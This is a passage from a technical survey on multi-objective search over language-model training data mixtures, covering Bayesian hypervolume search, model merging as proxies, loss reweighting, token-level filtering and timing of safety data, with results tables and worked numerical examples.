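The version for several runs at once is called qNEHVI, where q is the number of mixtures in a batch. It scores the batch as a whole, which discourages near-duplicates. A mixture predicted at (0.45, 0.35) would add 0.0025 alone, slightly more than F, but it and F together would add only 0.0029, while F and G together would add 0.0064.

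Batches matter in practice because 100 proxy runs that each take a day would last more than three months if run one after another. In *BoLT*, a benchmark for this kind of search, Chew, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that choosing five or ten mixtures at a time often worked about as well as choosing one at a time, with the same total of 200 runs.

### Results at an equal number of runs

In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) compared the noisy hypervolume search with random search. Their candidates were merged models, which average the parameters of existing models. Building and testing a candidate typically took four to nine minutes, which limited each search to about 100 candidates. They merged a model specialized in following instructions with one specialized in mathematics, and in half of the experiments added a third specialized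 in code. They scored candidates on 30% of each benchmark's questions during the search, then rescored the undominated merges on the other 70% so that merges would not keep an advantage gained by luck.

The table gives the average hypervolume on those held-out questions, where higher is better. Guided and random figures are comparable only within the same model family and row.

| Models merged | Merging method | Free parameters | Qwen, guided | Qwen, random | Llama, guided | Llama, random |
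|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Linear | 1 | 0.0659 | 0.0664 | 0.1036 | 0.1017 |
| Two | TIES | 4 | 0.0847 | 0.0739 | 0.1145 | 0.0764 |
| Two | Linear, by block of layers | 4 | 0.0737 | 0.0677 | 0.1057 | 0.0879 |
| Three | Linear | 2 | 0.0131 | 0.0129 | 0.0430 | 0.0367 |
| Three | TIES | 6 | 0.0184 | 0.0145 | 0.0429 | 0.0055 |
| Three | Linear, by block of layers | 8 | 0.0161 | 0.0144 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

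(TIES removes small parameter changes and resolves conflicts between the models before averaging.)

Guided search did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Some of the difference may come from its slightly larger budget, since its initial candidates, which included the unmerged models, came on top of the 100 guided steps. The gains were mostly larger when there were more parameters to choose. A mixture of three domains has two free shares, as does the linear merge of three models, where guided search improved hypervolume by 2% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. With so few domains, a developer loses little by spreading the runs over the simplex in advance. Guidance is more likely to be worth using for a mixture of nine domains, which has eight free shares.

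Chew and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on actual mixtures of instruction-following, mathematics and code data, using one mixture for the first half of training and another for the second. They then trained a small neural network on 5,931 results to predict the three test scores, and ran the searches on its predictions, with noise added to match that of real runs. NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, led for the first 100 rounds, but it used 50 simulated runs per round, while each Bayesian method used one. The hypervolume search and three other Bayesian methods overtook it after roughly 100 runs each, when it had used about 5,000.

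The neural network is only a fair substitute for training. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with real scores on held-out mixtures. Chew and colleagues used real training to confirm some of their rankings of search methods, but only for single-objective searches.

ParEGO, another method that overtook NSGA-II, is a repeated scalarized search. At each step it draws random score weights, combines the objectives into a Chebyshev-type score and picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement in that score. Agarwal and colleagues tested a noisy version of ParEGO on merges of two Qwen models. It ended with a higher hypervolume than the sequential version of qNEHVI for four of six merging methods and a lower one for the other two, with differences of only 0.0004 to 0.0029. At an equal number of runs, these results give little reason to prefer either approach on performance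 alone. ParEGO requires sensible units for its weights, while the hypervolume search requires a sensible reference point.

A developer with 60 proxy runs could also carry out five separate searches, each with fixed score weights and 12 runs. Neither paper tested this, but it looks like the worst option if each search ignores the others' results. By the Olmix rule of thumb, 12 runs are only just enough for three domains. The searches would find at most five frontier points, and fewer if two sets of weights led to the same mixture. ParEGO instead uses the results of all earlier runs, because a run's capability error and harmful-response rate are equally informative whatever the weights. Every option uses 60 training runs, and the calculations between runs take very little compute by comparison.

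The objectives in both studies were capabilities. A safety objective may be harder to add, because harm may not change smoothly enough with the mixture for a Gaussian process to predict it. The thresholds and reversals described in the previous section would make harm harder to predict. Noise may be less of an obstacle, since the mathematics score in Chew and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between repeat runs, slightly more than the sampling error of a harmful-response rate measured on 500 prompts.

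### Merged models as stand-ins for trained ones

Merging can also make a data-mixture search cheaper. The developer trains one expert per domain, all from the same base model Θ₀, and combines them:

Θ₀ + Σₖ αₖ(Θₖ − Θ₀)

If this merged model scores much like one trained on a mixture with shares αₖ, the developer can test hundreds of mixtures after training only a few experts.

*MergeMix* explains why this might work. Early in training, each domain moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and averaging separately trained experts gives the same result as training on the domains together. The results start to differ because training on one domain also changes the gradient of another domain's loss, and only a mixed run can respond to that change. This difference grows roughly with the square of the training length, while the parameter change common to both methods grows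 only in proportion to it.

An invented one-parameter example shows how far the average of two experts, each trained on one domain, can end up from a model trained on an even mixture of both. The losses on the two domains are ½(θ − 1)² and ½ · 9θ², and all three models start at θ = 0.5. After one training step of size 0.01, the experts are at 0.505 and 0.455, and their average is 0.48, the same as the mixed model. If all three train until they stop improving, the experts reach 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, but the mixed model reaches 0.1 because the second domain's loss is much steeper.

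*MergeMix* therefore starts from a pretrained model and trains each expert on at most 5 billion tokens. Four such experts take at most 20 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for ten trial runs of 200 billion. In a test with mathematics and code, the scores of merged and trained models followed the same trends as the ratio of the two changed, but at different levels. A constant offset doesn't change which mixtures dominate others, but it does mean that a merged model's score can't be used to check whether a mixture meets a limit, such as a harmful-response rate of at most 35%.

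A larger test comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training* (a different group from the one that studied 4chan text). They trained 96 reference models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens of a random mixture, and checked how well cheaper stand-ins ranked the same mixtures. Their method, DeMix, merges seven experts, each trained on half general text and half text from its own dataset. The correlations are averages over general, code and mathematics benchmarks:

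| Stand-ins | Total training tokens | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 trained proxies, 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 trained proxies, 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Merges of 7 experts, 2 billion tokens each | 15 billion | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Merges of 7 experts, 30 billion tokens each | 211 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |
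| Merges of 7 experts, 50 billion tokens each | 351 billion | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Merging matched the best trained proxies with less than a sixth of the tokens. The last column, which shows correlations within the best quarter of models, is less encouraging, and it matters more for a frontier because that is where the good mixtures are. Even its highest value is far below 0.8, and the small differences between its values mean little because the quarter contains only 24 models. With 30-billion-token experts, the correlation within that quarter was 0.97 for mathematics and zero for general ability. General scores may vary too little between good mixtures to rank them.

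Experts trained on a single domain can also be too different to merge well. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on code. As they gave the code expert more weight in the merge, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no merging weights came close to matching both experts at once. When they instead trained each copy on a 70/30 split of the two domains, the merged models did well on both tests across a wide range of merging weights.

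The second failure is more worrying for safety. Kim and colleagues merged a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length, hoping the result would switch between the two on request. It mostly adopted the style of whichever model had more weight, regardless of the prompt. Refusal also has to depend on the request. A merge of a safety expert and a mathematics expert might refuse harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, even if a model trained on both kinds of text would tell them apart. Kim and colleagues did not test refusals. Before relying on merged models as stand-ins for a safety objective, it is worth training models on a few of the mixtures and comparing their rates of harmful responses and over-refusal with those of the merged models.

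### Mixture-Trained Merging

Kim and colleagues turned the success of the 70/30 experts into a training method. It keeps several branches, one for each objective, and works in rounds:

1. Train each branch from the current shared model, on its own data mixture. In the first round, each branch uses a single domain.
2. Use qNEHVI to search over merge weights, and score every merged candidate on all the objectives.
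3. Make the candidate with the best average score the shared model for the next round.
4. For each branch, find the candidate that does best on that branch's objective without falling below a set score on the others, and use its merge weights to choose the branch's next data mixture.

Suppose the best mathematics candidate in the first round has weights of 0.7 on the mathematics branch, 0.2 on code and 0.1 on instruction-following. The mathematics branch then trains on a 70/20/10 mixture in the second round. In later rounds, the new mixture is the weighted average of the branches' current mixtures. An average can't be more extreme than the most extreme mixture in it, so the branches tend to become more alike. This makes them easier to merge, but it also makes the ends of the frontier harder to reach.

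The hypervolume search is useful here because the fourth step needs a good specialist for each objective, and a search on the average score might never find them. The final model is still a single compromise. The main text describes selecting it by the average of the normalized scores, while an appendix describes a rule that favours the weakest objective, and the two rules could lead to different models. Because the average is a weighted sum, selecting by it could never yield a model like run C, even if the search had found one.

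In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues used Qwen and OLMo base models with four and seven billion parameters and trained each branch on 10,000 examples. For both models, the iterative method had the highest average score on mathematics, code and instruction-following tests, ahead of *MergeMix* and the merging methods they tried. It used 0.70 to 0.75 times the training budget of the single-objective experts, while *MergeMix* used twice the experts' budget because it trains a new model after its search.

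They also applied the recipe found on the four-billion-parameter model to one with half a billion parameters, without repeating the search. The transferred recipe averaged 37.5 on three tests, compared with 34.1 for an equal-weight merge and 33.4 for training on an even mixture. But the equal-weight merge scored higher in mathematics, 37.0 to 32.0, so neither dominates the other.

The candidate set from the last round is the more useful output for a developer who wants a frontier. Each undominated candidate is a merged model that is ready to use, whereas *MergeMix* and DeMix use merged models only to predict the results of training. Moving from one candidate to another takes no further training. However, the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and branches that train for as long as a pretraining run could diverge too much to merge.

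### Sequential searches for a single score

Several other methods choose runs one at a time or in rounds, but optimize a single score. ADMIRE-BayesOpt fits a Gaussian process to the average of all validation scores and trains next on the mixture with the largest expected improvement. A second version also chooses the size of each proxy model. It estimates how much information each candidate run would provide about the best score achievable at full size, divides that by the compute the run needs, and picks the run with the highest ratio. This is called multi-fidelity search because small models take less compute to train but predict the large model's results less accurately.

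Chen and colleagues tested both versions by looking up results from completed runs. On the RegMix runs, the version with a fixed proxy size used 24 units of compute to find the best available mixture, the multi-fidelity version used 7.7, and the best existing method that trained directly at the target size used 45. They also fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on mixtures of 17 instruction datasets, including safety data, and released the results of 460 runs. In this setting, searching with half-billion-parameter proxies led to an average score of 59.19 for the seven-billion-parameter model, and searching at full size led to 59.35. The methods' main advantage is that they find similar mixtures with much less compute.

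In the released runs, the mixture with the best overall average at seven billion parameters was close to the worst on HumanEval, a programming test, and the mixture with the worst average beat it on several individual tests. Chen and colleagues warn that an average can hide such differences, and suggest that people who care about particular evaluations, such as safety, may need something other than a simple mean.

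ADMIRE-BayesOpt would be easy to adapt if the proxy size were fixed. It would need one Gaussian process per objective, and expected hypervolume improvement in place of expected improvement. A first test could use the 460 runs and would take little compute, since their individual benchmark scores are public.

In the multi-fidelity version, the criterion has to estimate what we learn about the large model's frontier from a small model's run. The hypervolume that the run adds directly is the wrong measure of its value, because a small model's result isn't a point on the large model's frontier. Chew and colleagues included two multi-objective versions of the information-based criterion in their comparison, but only with a single model size.

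In *Data Mixture Optimization*, Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) let the search choose both model size and training length. The search picks the run with the largest expected improvement per unit of compute, so an expected gain of 0.003 from a run that uses one unit beats a gain of 0.010 from a run that uses ten. To test it, they trained 472 models with 20 million to one billion parameters on mixtures of five SlimPajama domains, then fitted a small neural network to predict the outcome of any run. In runs simulated with this network, their search found the best mixture 2.6 to 3.3 times faster than random search or a method that could vary only training length.

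In these experiments, 32 runs stopped before the halfway point predicted final losses better than 16 full-length runs using the same total compute, explaining 82% of the variation instead of 69%. Adding results from 700-million-parameter models also made predictions for the one-billion-parameter models much more accurate, although adding still smaller models didn't help further. The simulator of Yen and colleagues predicts 11 measures, including losses on seven domains and accuracy on three tests, but each search optimized only one. Optimizing several at once would raise the same problem as in ADMIRE-BayesOpt of how to value small runs.

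CLIMB, a 2025 method that groups documents into clusters and treats the clusters as domains, trains proxies in rounds, with a standard schedule of 64, then 32, then 16. After each round, it uses a fitted surface to choose promising mixtures for the next. DeMix follows the same schedule with merged models and scores them by their average rank across benchmarks. Both methods could handle several objectives with a modest change. The developer would fit a surface to each objective and, in each new round, sample mixtures whose predicted results are undominated instead of those with the best single score. DeMix would also have to drop its final step, which averages the 128 top-ranked mixtures into one. *MergeMix* already fits a separate surface to each capability, so it would need little further change.

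Small or unfinished proxies are harder to use when one objective is safety. Loss can be measured at any point in a run, but to measure the harmful-response rate after post-training, the developer has to post-train each checkpoint they want to score. A full-length post-training recipe could take more compute than pretraining a small proxy. Small models may also fail to show an effect at all, as in the biography experiments. A multi-fidelity search should therefore include some full-size proxies from the start, so that the developer has a chance to see where the small ones give misleading results.

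## Testing whether other training choices move the frontier

All the methods so far vary the mixture weights and keep the rest of the training recipe fixed, including the learning rate, the optimizer and the order of the data. The frontier they produce holds only for that recipe. A different recipe might give a result that no mixture could reach under the old one. Some of the apparent conflict between objectives would then come from the recipe rather than the data.

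A changed recipe has to beat the whole frontier, not just the run that used the same mixture. In the invented example, if the developer retrains run B's mixture with one change to the recipe and gets a capability error of 0.37 and a harmful-response rate of 0.33, the result dominates C. Moving from B to C raised capability error by 14 points, but the new recipe reduces harm slightly more while raising capability error by only 1 point, so most of that trade-off wasn't due to the data. If the new result were (0.45, 0.37) instead, it would be undominated, but it would lie between B and C, where another mixture might have landed with the old recipe. The developer could check by training such a mixture with that recipe.

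### Learning rate and optimizer

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually give every proxy run the same one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is risky because the learning rate can change which dataset ranks higher. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a public web corpus, and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate, the original corpus gave a lower validation loss and a higher average on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures, averaged over three seeds. Batch size, weight decay and the number of tokens per parameter affected the rankings less.

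A single training step shows why this can happen. With learning rate η, the validation loss changes by roughly

−ηa + ½η²c

Here, a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and c measures how much the step overshoots because the loss surface is curved. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.9 and c = 4. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0088. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07, so the ranking reverses.

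Wang and colleagues argue that each dataset should be judged at its own best settings, since developers will tune the final run anyway. Tuning every small proxy model would take too many runs, so they suggest training the proxies with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, where the first-order term dominates the change in loss. This raised the rank correlation between dataset rankings from the proxies and from fully tuned one-billion-parameter models above 0.95 across 23 datasets. The method ranks datasets by validation loss. A model trained at such a low rate learns very little, so its replies to harmful requests would probably be useless for measuring safety, and the developer would still have to tune the learning rate for at least a few mixtures.

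The optimizer matters too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of general web text, which they call knowledge, and worked mathematics problems. (This is not the group that studied 4chan text.) They used three ratios of knowledge to mathematics and three optimizers: AdamW, Muon and their own ActGD. Each cell gives accuracy on MMLU and then on GSM8K, so higher is better:

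| Optimizer | 7:1 | 3:1 | 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 31.30 / 21.91 | 31.98 / 37.07 | 31.58 / 54.66 |
| Muon | 31.40 / 27.67 | 32.16 / 43.67 | 31.67 / 59.89 |
| ActGD | 31.82 / 28.58 | 31.59 / 39.95 | 31.53 / 54.89 |

Muon dominates AdamW at every ratio. The ratios on the frontier also vary with the optimizer. With AdamW or Muon, the 3:1 mixture dominates the 7:1 mixture, while with ActGD none of the three mixtures dominates another. This difference could be luck, because the MMLU gaps behind it are all below one point and each result comes from a single run. Muon's lead over AdamW on GSM8K is less likely to be luck, because it is five to seven points at all three ratios.

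### Loss weights at fixed exposure

A domain's share of the tokens determines how much of its text the model reads, which Li and colleagues call exposure. It also determines how strongly the domain influences each update. A loss weight, which multiplies the domain's training loss, changes the influence and leaves the exposure alone. If domain i has share wᵢ, loss weight αᵢ and average gradient gᵢ in the current batch, plain gradient descent changes the parameters by

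−η Σᵢ αᵢwᵢgᵢ

At 7:1, mathematics has 12.5% of the tokens. Doubling its loss weight gives it 2/9, or 22%, of the total weight. A 7:2 mixture would give it the same share, but would also increase mathematics text from 3.75 billion tokens to 6.67 billion and reduce knowledge text from 26.25 billion to 23.33 billion.

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues used Muon, kept the loss weights equal for the first 20,000 of about 57,000 steps and then raised the one on mathematics:

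| Knowledge to mathematics | Loss weight on mathematics | MMLU | GSM8K | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 1 | 31.40 | 27.67 | No |
| 7:1 | 2 | 32.27 | 38.59 | Yes |
| 7:1 | 3 | 32.08 | 42.46 | No |
| 7:1 | 4 | 32.07 | 43.29 | No |
| 7:1 | 7 | 31.19 | 48.98 | No |
| 3:1 | 1 | 32.16 | 43.67 | No |
| 3:1 | 2 | 32.20 | 51.40 | Yes |
| 3:1 | 3 | 31.75 | 56.71 | Yes |
| 3:1 | 4 | 31.44 | 56.41 | No |
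| 3:1 | 7 | 30.89 | 58.23 | No |
| 1:1 | 1 | 31.67 | 59.89 | Yes |

Doubling the loss weight at 7:1 raised MMLU by 0.87 points and GSM8K by 10.92, with the same text. The GSM8K gain is about six standard errors, given the size of the test. The MMLU gain is only about one and a half, and one run per cell is not enough to estimate the variation between seeds. But doubling the weight also raised MMLU by 0.73 points with AdamW and 0.83 with ActGD, which makes a real MMLU gain more likely.

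This doesn't show that the frontier moved, because the 7:1 baseline was weak. Using more mathematics text, at 3:1 with equal loss weights, also dominates it. Compared with that 3:1 run, the 7:1 run with a doubled weight is 0.11 points better on MMLU and 5.08 points worse on GSM8K. The better evidence is at 3:1, where doubling the weight added 7.73 points on GSM8K and left MMLU essentially unchanged. That result is also above a straight line between the ordinary 3:1 and 1:1 results, but the gap is about 0.3 points of MMLU, which is within the noise.

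A domain's share of the training tokens matters even when its total weight in the loss is held fixed. A 7:1 mixture with a loss weight of 7 on mathematics gives the two domains equal total weight, as a 1:1 mixture does, but the 1:1 mixture dominates it and leads by 11 points on GSM8K. Part of the gap may come from the early steps, when the loss weights were equal. These results suggest that loss weights and token shares are not interchangeable, although DoReMi's last step treats them that way by converting one into the other.

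Loss weights are most useful when text is scarce. Li and colleagues had 17.2 billion tokens of mathematics. A 240-billion-token run at 3:1 would need 60 billion tokens of mathematics, or about three and a half passes through what they had, whereas raising the loss weight requires no extra text. The same could apply to safety text, but they measured only capabilities and warn that reweighting may change how much harmful content in the training data affects the model.

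### Why separate weights can help

Li and colleagues also proved that, in linear regression with two domains, if the developer fixes a mixture and tunes a separate learning rate for each domain, no other mixture with a single shared learning rate can dominate the result. For plain gradient descent, a separate learning rate is equivalent to a loss weight.

The simplest case has one parameter per domain. If each batch contains n examples from a domain, one step multiplies that domain's expected loss by

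(1 − x)² + 2x²/n

where x is the domain's share times its learning rate times the curvature of its loss. The best x is n/(n + 2), which makes the factor 2/(n + 2). Take a batch of 16 split evenly between domains with curvatures of 2.5 and 1. The best learning rates are 0.64 and 1.6, and with them both losses fall to 20% of their previous value at each step. With a shared rate of 0.64, the second loss falls only to 49%. Giving the second domain 12 of the 16 examples would help it, but the first would then have four, and its loss could fall to 33% at best. Any change of mixture takes examples from one of the domains, and that domain then does worse than before, whatever the learning rate.

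The proof assumes that the domains affect separate parameters, that the labels have no noise and that every step uses fresh examples. Real domains share parameters, so improving one can help or harm another. Muon and AdamW also rescale gradients, which breaks the exact match between loss weights and learning rates. The proposition shows how loss weights could reach results that mixtures can't, but it doesn't imply that they will in a language model.

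To avoid searching for the weights, Li and colleagues proposed LARE (Loss-Adaptive Reweighting under fixed Exposure). It keeps a running average of each domain's loss and weights that domain's loss in proportion to 1/√loss, scaled so that the average weight over the training tokens is one. For example, if knowledge text makes up 90% of the tokens and has a loss of 3.2, and mathematics makes up 10% and has a loss of 0.8, their weights are 0.91 and 1.82.

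The square root comes from a model of a simple classifier trained on data with a few wrong labels. As the wrong labels become rarer, the typical size of the noise in the gradient shrinks in proportion to the square root of the lowest achievable loss. Dividing by that square root gives each domain about the same amount of noise. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so LARE uses the current loss instead, which the theorem doesn't justify.

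In all nine comparisons (three optimizers and three ratios), LARE raised GSM8K by 5 to 12 points. MMLU rose slightly at 7:1, barely changed at 3:1 and fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points at 1:1, so at 1:1 LARE improved mathematics but reduced knowledge. LARE doesn't always find the best weight, since a fixed weight of 3 scored higher on both tests with AdamW at 7:1. In a 240-billion-token run that included code, LARE improved all five benchmarks, with GSM8K rising from 29.7 to 46.8 and MMLU from 34.1 to 35.0.

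LARE's results are less favorable on validation loss. In models of 124 to 774 million parameters, LARE lowered the loss on mathematics by about 6% but raised the loss on knowledge text by 0.3–0.5%. So neither method dominates the other when domain losses are the objectives.

*Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) separates loss weights from sampling weights for a different reason. In linear regression, the best loss weight for a domain is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in its labels. The best number of examples to sample is proportional to importance × loss weight × gradient spread, because a domain with varied gradients needs more examples for a reliable average. Suppose two equally important domains have noise variances of 1 and 20, and the second has five times the gradient spread. The ratio of their loss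 weights should be 20:1, but the ratio of their sampling shares should be 20:5, or 4:1.

In this scheme, the algorithm averages the gradients within each domain before weighting them, so sampling more from a domain makes its gradient more accurate without giving the domain more influence. Both theories give noisy domains less influence, but by different amounts. The lowest achievable squared error equals the noise variance, so a domain with four times the loss gets a quarter of the weight under Salmani and colleagues' rule and half under LARE. Both rules treat a high loss the same way whether the text is noisy or the model hasn't learned it yet. Neither accounts for how much the developer cares about each domain's effect on safety.

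The evidence for the 2025 theory comes from linear and logistic regression and a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In the digit experiment, loss weights helped but sampling weights didn't. The theory also assumes that examples are independent, and tokens in a document aren't. It supports treating the two weights as separate controls, but its formulas aren't ready for setting them in a language model.

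### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A developer can reduce a model's hazardous knowledge by giving hazardous documents a smaller share of the training data, or none. This also removes whatever else those documents teach. For example, an article about growing vegetables might mention *E. coli* in one sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents can only remove that sentence by removing the entire article.

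The token filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* has two versions. Loss masking lets the model read the flagged tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other version replaces them with a placeholder. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related knowledge the model should keep. A good filter therefore produces a model with high loss on medical text and low loss on biology text.

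A classifier estimates how likely each token is to be medical, and the developer filters out tokens that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more medical text, but also more biology. The researchers set thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each one. Plotting the models' medical loss against their biology loss gives a curve, much as changing a domain's share does. The researchers repeated this with a classifier that filters whole documents. The token-filtered models had lower biology loss at equal medical loss, so a frontier estimated by dropping whole documents would overstate how much biology the developer has to give up.

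Better classification probably doesn't explain token filtering's advantage, since the document classifier had the higher F1 score on its own task, 0.94 compared with 0.89. Loss could be a biased measure because masking acts directly on it, so the researchers also tested 1.8-billion-parameter models with multiple-choice questions. Token filtering reduced accuracy on two medical exams to close to chance, lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects.

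The gap between the methods grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the medical loss of the model with placeholders using about 1/7,000 of the compute, and that of the document-filtered model using about 1/30. Both figures come from a single threshold for each method and don't hold biology loss equal, so the sweep is the fairer comparison, though it covers only one model size. Very aggressive filtering raised the loss on every kind of text, and randomly changing even a few of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. The approach suits subjects that a classifier can recognise from a phrase. It may work less well for a trait such as toxicity, which depends more on how the words are used.

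### Keeping harmful text but changing the objective

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues showed that the training objective can matter as much as the choice of text. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. An automated scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data.

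Filtering discarded the worst documents and repeated the others to fill the token budget. The alternative that worked best, conditional training, kept all the documents. It put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on its score, and then trained the model in the usual way. The researchers started with the "good" marker when generating text, so the model could learn from bad text without imitating it.

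They measured capability by how far a model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was on the frontier for all three faults. In the toxicity task, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and beat every alternative on both toxicity and capability. Filtering also reduced the faults well, but it lost more capability than any other method on personal information and code style. A developer who could only vary the share of bad text would have seen a much harsher trade-off than conditional training offered.

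The result has exceptions, since filtering produced the cleanest code style and was the only alternative to match ordinary training on HumanEval when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. The capability measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to label the training data and grade the finished models, so some of the improvement may reflect the scorers' quirks. The models were tiny by current standards. Still, these problems don't explain why filtering lost more capability than conditional training, since both methods used the same scorers.

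Adding the markers only in the second half of the training data was less effective than using them throughout. The model's score for personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 for markers throughout. It also saw half as many markers, so the difference may be due to the amount of marked text as well as its timing.

### When safety text enters the run

Sam and colleagues studied timing in more detail, with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. All runs began with text rated safe. Three added rewritten harmful text, refusals and ethics lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth, labelled 100%, never added them. Some versions also put a warning marker in harmful text. SafeBeam uses this marker to select which continuations to drop.

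Average accuracy on seven capability tests was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for safe text only. The 0% start didn't harm capability, but its advantage over safe text only comes mostly from one trivia test, where it scored 12.7% compared with 6.0%.

The safest starting point depended on how the model generated its replies. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and training on safe text alone gave the least safe base model. After benign fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start did best. With SafeBeam, the 0% start was safest at all three stages, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning marker meant. Against an automated search for jailbreaks, however, the 20% and 60% starts held up best with SafeBeam, while timing made no clear difference with ordinary sampling.

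After fine-tuning, the 20% start is safer under ordinary sampling and the 0% start scores half a point higher on capability, so both are on the frontier. With SafeBeam, the 0% start is best on both measures if the jailbreak search is left out. An early start slightly increased over-refusal with SafeBeam, but more of the replies that SafeBeam allowed were helpful.

These results don't separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts training on safety text earlier also trains on more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but note that more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer. Quantity could still explain the results if safety peaks at a moderate amount of such text, regardless of timing. A cleaner test would use 30 billion tokens of safety text in every run, either as 5% of the whole run or as 12.5% of the last 40%. The error bars also seem to cover variation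 between sampled replies, not between pretraining runs.

The order of training data can matter even when the amount of each type is fixed. Li and colleagues trained Muon models on the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics in different orders. Knowledge followed by mathematics gave 29.45 on MMLU and 36.62 on GSM8K. The reverse order gave 31.78 and 0.76, because the model lost almost all its mathematical ability. Mixing the two throughout gave 31.40 and 27.67. Mixing them and doubling the loss weight on mathematics dominated all three schedules, so none of the three is on the frontier, even though none dominates another.

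### Choosing which controls to test

Estimating a new frontier for every possible recipe would take too many runs. By the Olmix rule of thumb, a frontier over three domains needs 12 proxy runs, so four alternative recipes would need 48. A shorter procedure can eliminate most of them:

1. List the settings that the developer could still change in the final run. Leave out any that wouldn't survive release, such as a marker that users of a base model won't add.
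2. Try two more learning rates at each end of the current frontier. If the two ends need different rates, tune the rate for each mixture before testing anything else.
3. For every other control, retrain one mixture from the middle of the frontier with the same text and seed. If the control gives a domain more influence, also train the ordinary mixture that would give it the same influence, such as 7:2 for a doubled loss weight at 7:1.
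4. Compare each result with the whole frontier on every objective, including over-refusal. Drop the control if an ordinary mixture does as well or if the gain is no larger than the variation between seeds.
5. Test the remaining controls at both ends of the frontier. If one helps everywhere, adopt it and estimate the frontier again. If it helps only with some mixtures, add it to the search as another variable.

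This takes 13 runs if there are four controls, one of them a loss weight, and two reach the last step. Four runs are for learning rates, five are in the third step, and four are at the ends. Loss weights are a good first test because they need no new text or classifier. Token filtering is worth testing when the developer wants to remove a well-defined subject, and timing is worth testing when there is too little safety text to use throughout training. Timing tests need complete runs because shortening a run changes both when the model trains on the safety text and how much training follows.

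A control that works at full size can also appear ineffective in a small proxy. LARE lowered the GSM8K score of a 124-million-parameter model from 2.7% to 1.7%, but raised that of a 774-million-parameter model from 11.4% to 18.7%. The smaller model was too weak for GSM8K to be informative, though its loss on mathematics had already fallen by 5.7%. A control that improves the relevant loss but not the benchmark is worth trying once in a larger proxy before it is dropped.

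## Confirming the frontier and choosing a mixture

An estimated frontier usually looks better than the true one because the developer keeps the mixtures with the best scores, and some of those scores are good only by luck. Suppose ten mixtures are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten scores will be 1.54 points too high on average, and a second run of the same mixture would score lower by that amount on average.

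Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal quality. The winner's score is at least as good as the score of the truly best option, while its true quality is no better. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by at least as much as the best option's score does. Since the best option's score is correct on average, the winner's score is on average at least as good as its true quality.

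With two objectives, a mixture can appear on the frontier because of favorable noise on only one of them, so noise alone can look like a trade-off. If the ten equal mixtures had independent noise on capability and safety, the highest capability score would on average be 1.54 points too high, and so would the highest safety score.

Ten mixtures with equal true values are the worst case. For two options, the expected exaggeration is 0.56 standard deviations if their true values are equal and 0.21 if they are two standard deviations apart. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for separated options in 2007, but the bias still shrank as the gap grew. The bias also shrinks when the options share errors. If every mixture is tested on the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all their scores, which changes the ranking less than independent errors would.

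The bias is large enough to matter on real benchmarks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

### Fresh runs and fresh questions

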